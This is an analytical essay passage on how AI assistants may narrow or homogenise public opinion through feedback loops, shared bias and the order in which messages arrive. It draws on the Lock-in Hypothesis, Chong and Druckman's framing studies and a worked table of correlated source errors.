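AI systems learn from people whose views earlier AI systems may have influenced. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) argues that this problem goes beyond AI-written text getting into the training data. If an assistant has persuaded someone to support a policy, a post she writes about it without help still carries the assistant's influence, and a developer that removed every AI-written sentence from its data would keep her post.

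*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models this loop mathematically. Each person gathers evidence about an unknown quantity and tells an AI system what they believe. The system combines everyone's beliefs and reports the result back. People treat the report as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what they told the system, so they count their own evidence twice. They then report their increased confidence to the system, and the cycle repeats.

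Whether the group gets stuck depends on how much the people and the AI trust each other. The group will almost certainly fail to settle on the truth if:

number of people × AI's trust in each person × each person's trust in the AI > 1

A trust of 1 means treating the other's belief as being as reliable as stated, and a trust of 0.1 means giving it a tenth of that weight. With 100 people, the loop reinforces itself once both kinds of trust exceed 0.1. With millions of people, much less trust would be enough, though Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to trust each source less as groups get larger. The model also leaves out fact-checking and anything the AI learns from sources other than these people. It concerns a quantity with a true value, so it applies more directly to the cost of a carbon tax than to how much people should care about the climate.

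Qiu and colleagues analysed a year of real conversations between 167,062 people and OpenAI's models, measuring the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages. Variety fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo. On their main measure, the trend turned downward after each of the three model updates they could study, as they would expect if newer models were feeding users' ideas back to them. They call this evidence preliminary because something else might have changed at the same time. People can also mention fewer concepts without agreeing more about them.

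Older institutions have similar loops. Pupils grow up to become teachers, and politicians poll voters whom their own speeches have influenced. But a school's loop takes a generation, while a company can release a new model within months. This leaves less time to notice an error before the next model learns it.

The loop creates a further difficulty for anyone who wants AI systems to follow society's values. Baum points out that someone could control such a system by changing the society. They might ask people loaded questions, or forcibly assimilate or even kill groups that disagree. The system would then follow the values that remained. Baum concludes that its designers need a standard for telling good influence from bad, and that they cannot derive it from society's combined values because the standard itself affects which values get combined.

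### Competition as a standard

Several of these differences matter because they could leave people with fewer independent influences to weigh against each other. This suggests judging a public's preferences by whether rival influences had a fair chance to compete. Hayek's reply to Galbraith used a similar idea about competing producers.

The political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman tested how competition between arguments affects opinion in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007). Participants read arguments about a plan to limit urban growth or about an extremist group's right to hold a rally. Chong and Druckman had identified beforehand which arguments people found strong and which weak. One strong argument for the urban growth plan was that it would protect open space, and one against it was that it would make housing more expensive.

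A strong argument on its own moved opinion. When people read strong arguments from both sides, the effects largely cancelled out. When they read a strong argument and a weak one, opinion usually moved toward the strong one, and the weak one could backfire. An argument's strength mattered more than repetition. This is somewhat reassuring about AI systems that can flood a debate with messages, but the AI models in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments gained their advantage by making many different claims rather than repeating one.

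Competition between messages can protect people less when the messages arrive at different times. In a 2010 study, Chong and Druckman found that competing messages cancelled out when people received them together, but that most people gave more weight to the latest message when the messages came days or weeks apart. People who thought about the messages more carefully tended to stick with the earlier ones. In 2012, Druckman, Jordan Fein and Thomas Leeper let participants in a study of health care policy choose some of their own information, and found that early arguments dominated and people rejected later ones. If many people ask an assistant about an issue before they hear about it anywhere else, the assistant could have a lasting advantage even over rivals with equally good arguments.

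These experiments also have a baseline, the opinions of people who read neither argument, and older influences had already shaped those opinions. When the arguments cancel out, opinion stays close to that baseline.

### How shared bias survives averaging

Simple arithmetic shows why the number of independent sources matters. Suppose that each source shifts its audience's opinions by a random amount, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 5 points. Suppose also that 1,000 sources have equally large audiences and that their biases are independent. The standard deviation of the shift in average opinion is then:

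5 ÷ √1,000 ≈ 0.16 points

Some sources push opinion up and others push it down, so most of the bias cancels out. If everyone relies on a single source, nothing cancels and the standard deviation stays at 5 points. Relaxing the assumptions gives results between these two.

| Sources | Standard deviation of the shift in average opinion |
|---|---|
| 1,000 independent sources with equal audiences | 0.16 points |
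| 1,000 equal sources, with a correlation of 0.1 between any two | 1.6 points |
| Five independent sources with equal audiences | 2.2 points |
| 1,000 independent sources, one of which has half the audience | 2.5 points |
| Five equal sources, with a correlation of 0.5 between any two | 3.9 points |
| One source | 5 points |

Even a correlation of 0.1 between the errors of 1,000 sources makes the typical error of their average about ten times larger than if they were independent, and adding more sources would hardly reduce it. Similarity between AI systems could therefore matter even if a country had dozens of them. But nobody has measured how strongly their political biases correlate, and the similarity of the metaphors they use is a poor guide to that.

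The calculation also assumes that the biases average zero. If all 1,000 sources slanted 3 points in the same direction, averaging would not reduce the slant. The calculation also describes only average opinion. If each person uses only one source, a typical person is still several points away from where she would otherwise be, even though the biases cancel out across the country.

A national curriculum and a broadcasting monopoly both belong in the bottom row of the table, so shared bias is not unique to AI. A critic who objects to it has to object to those institutions too, or explain what else makes them acceptable. But this also weakens the parity argument, because an AI company cannot defend its influence by comparing itself with a newspaper that has hundreds of independent rivals if its market is closer to a broadcasting monopoly. It would have to show that it is as accountable as people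 expect a monopoly broadcaster or a ministry of education to be.

### Objections to relying on competition

Competition does not necessarily favour the truth. Chong and Druckman classed arguments as strong if people found them persuasive, and a false argument can pass that test. If one newspaper invents a shocking story and its honest rival loses readers, both had a chance to compete, but the public is worse informed. Supporters of the standard can add a rule against deception, as many countries do for advertising, but then they are no longer relying on competition alone.

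Having many sources never made influence neutral either. A country might have 1,000 newspapers that disagree about taxes but all belong to wealthy men and never report what their owners' servants think. The owners' shared biases would not cancel out. The critic therefore has to say which viewpoints a fair competition should include, and people who disagree about politics will probably disagree about that too.

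AI may also widen the range of views that people encounter. Qiu and colleagues suggest that variety may have risen in some of their data because people made better use of the models' versatility. In *DeliberationBench*, talking to AI models about policy did not make people's opinions more alike. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably made models' answers more varied.

Each person can encounter a wider range of views even as the public becomes more uniform. Suppose one town reads only a left-wing newspaper and another reads only a right-wing one. Both then switch to the same AI assistant, which presents each side's case but never mentions a third position that the two newspapers also ignored. Everyone now hears more arguments, and the towns may come to agree more. But if the assistant has a slant, it pushes both towns in the same direction, and neither town has a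 newspaper left to point it out.
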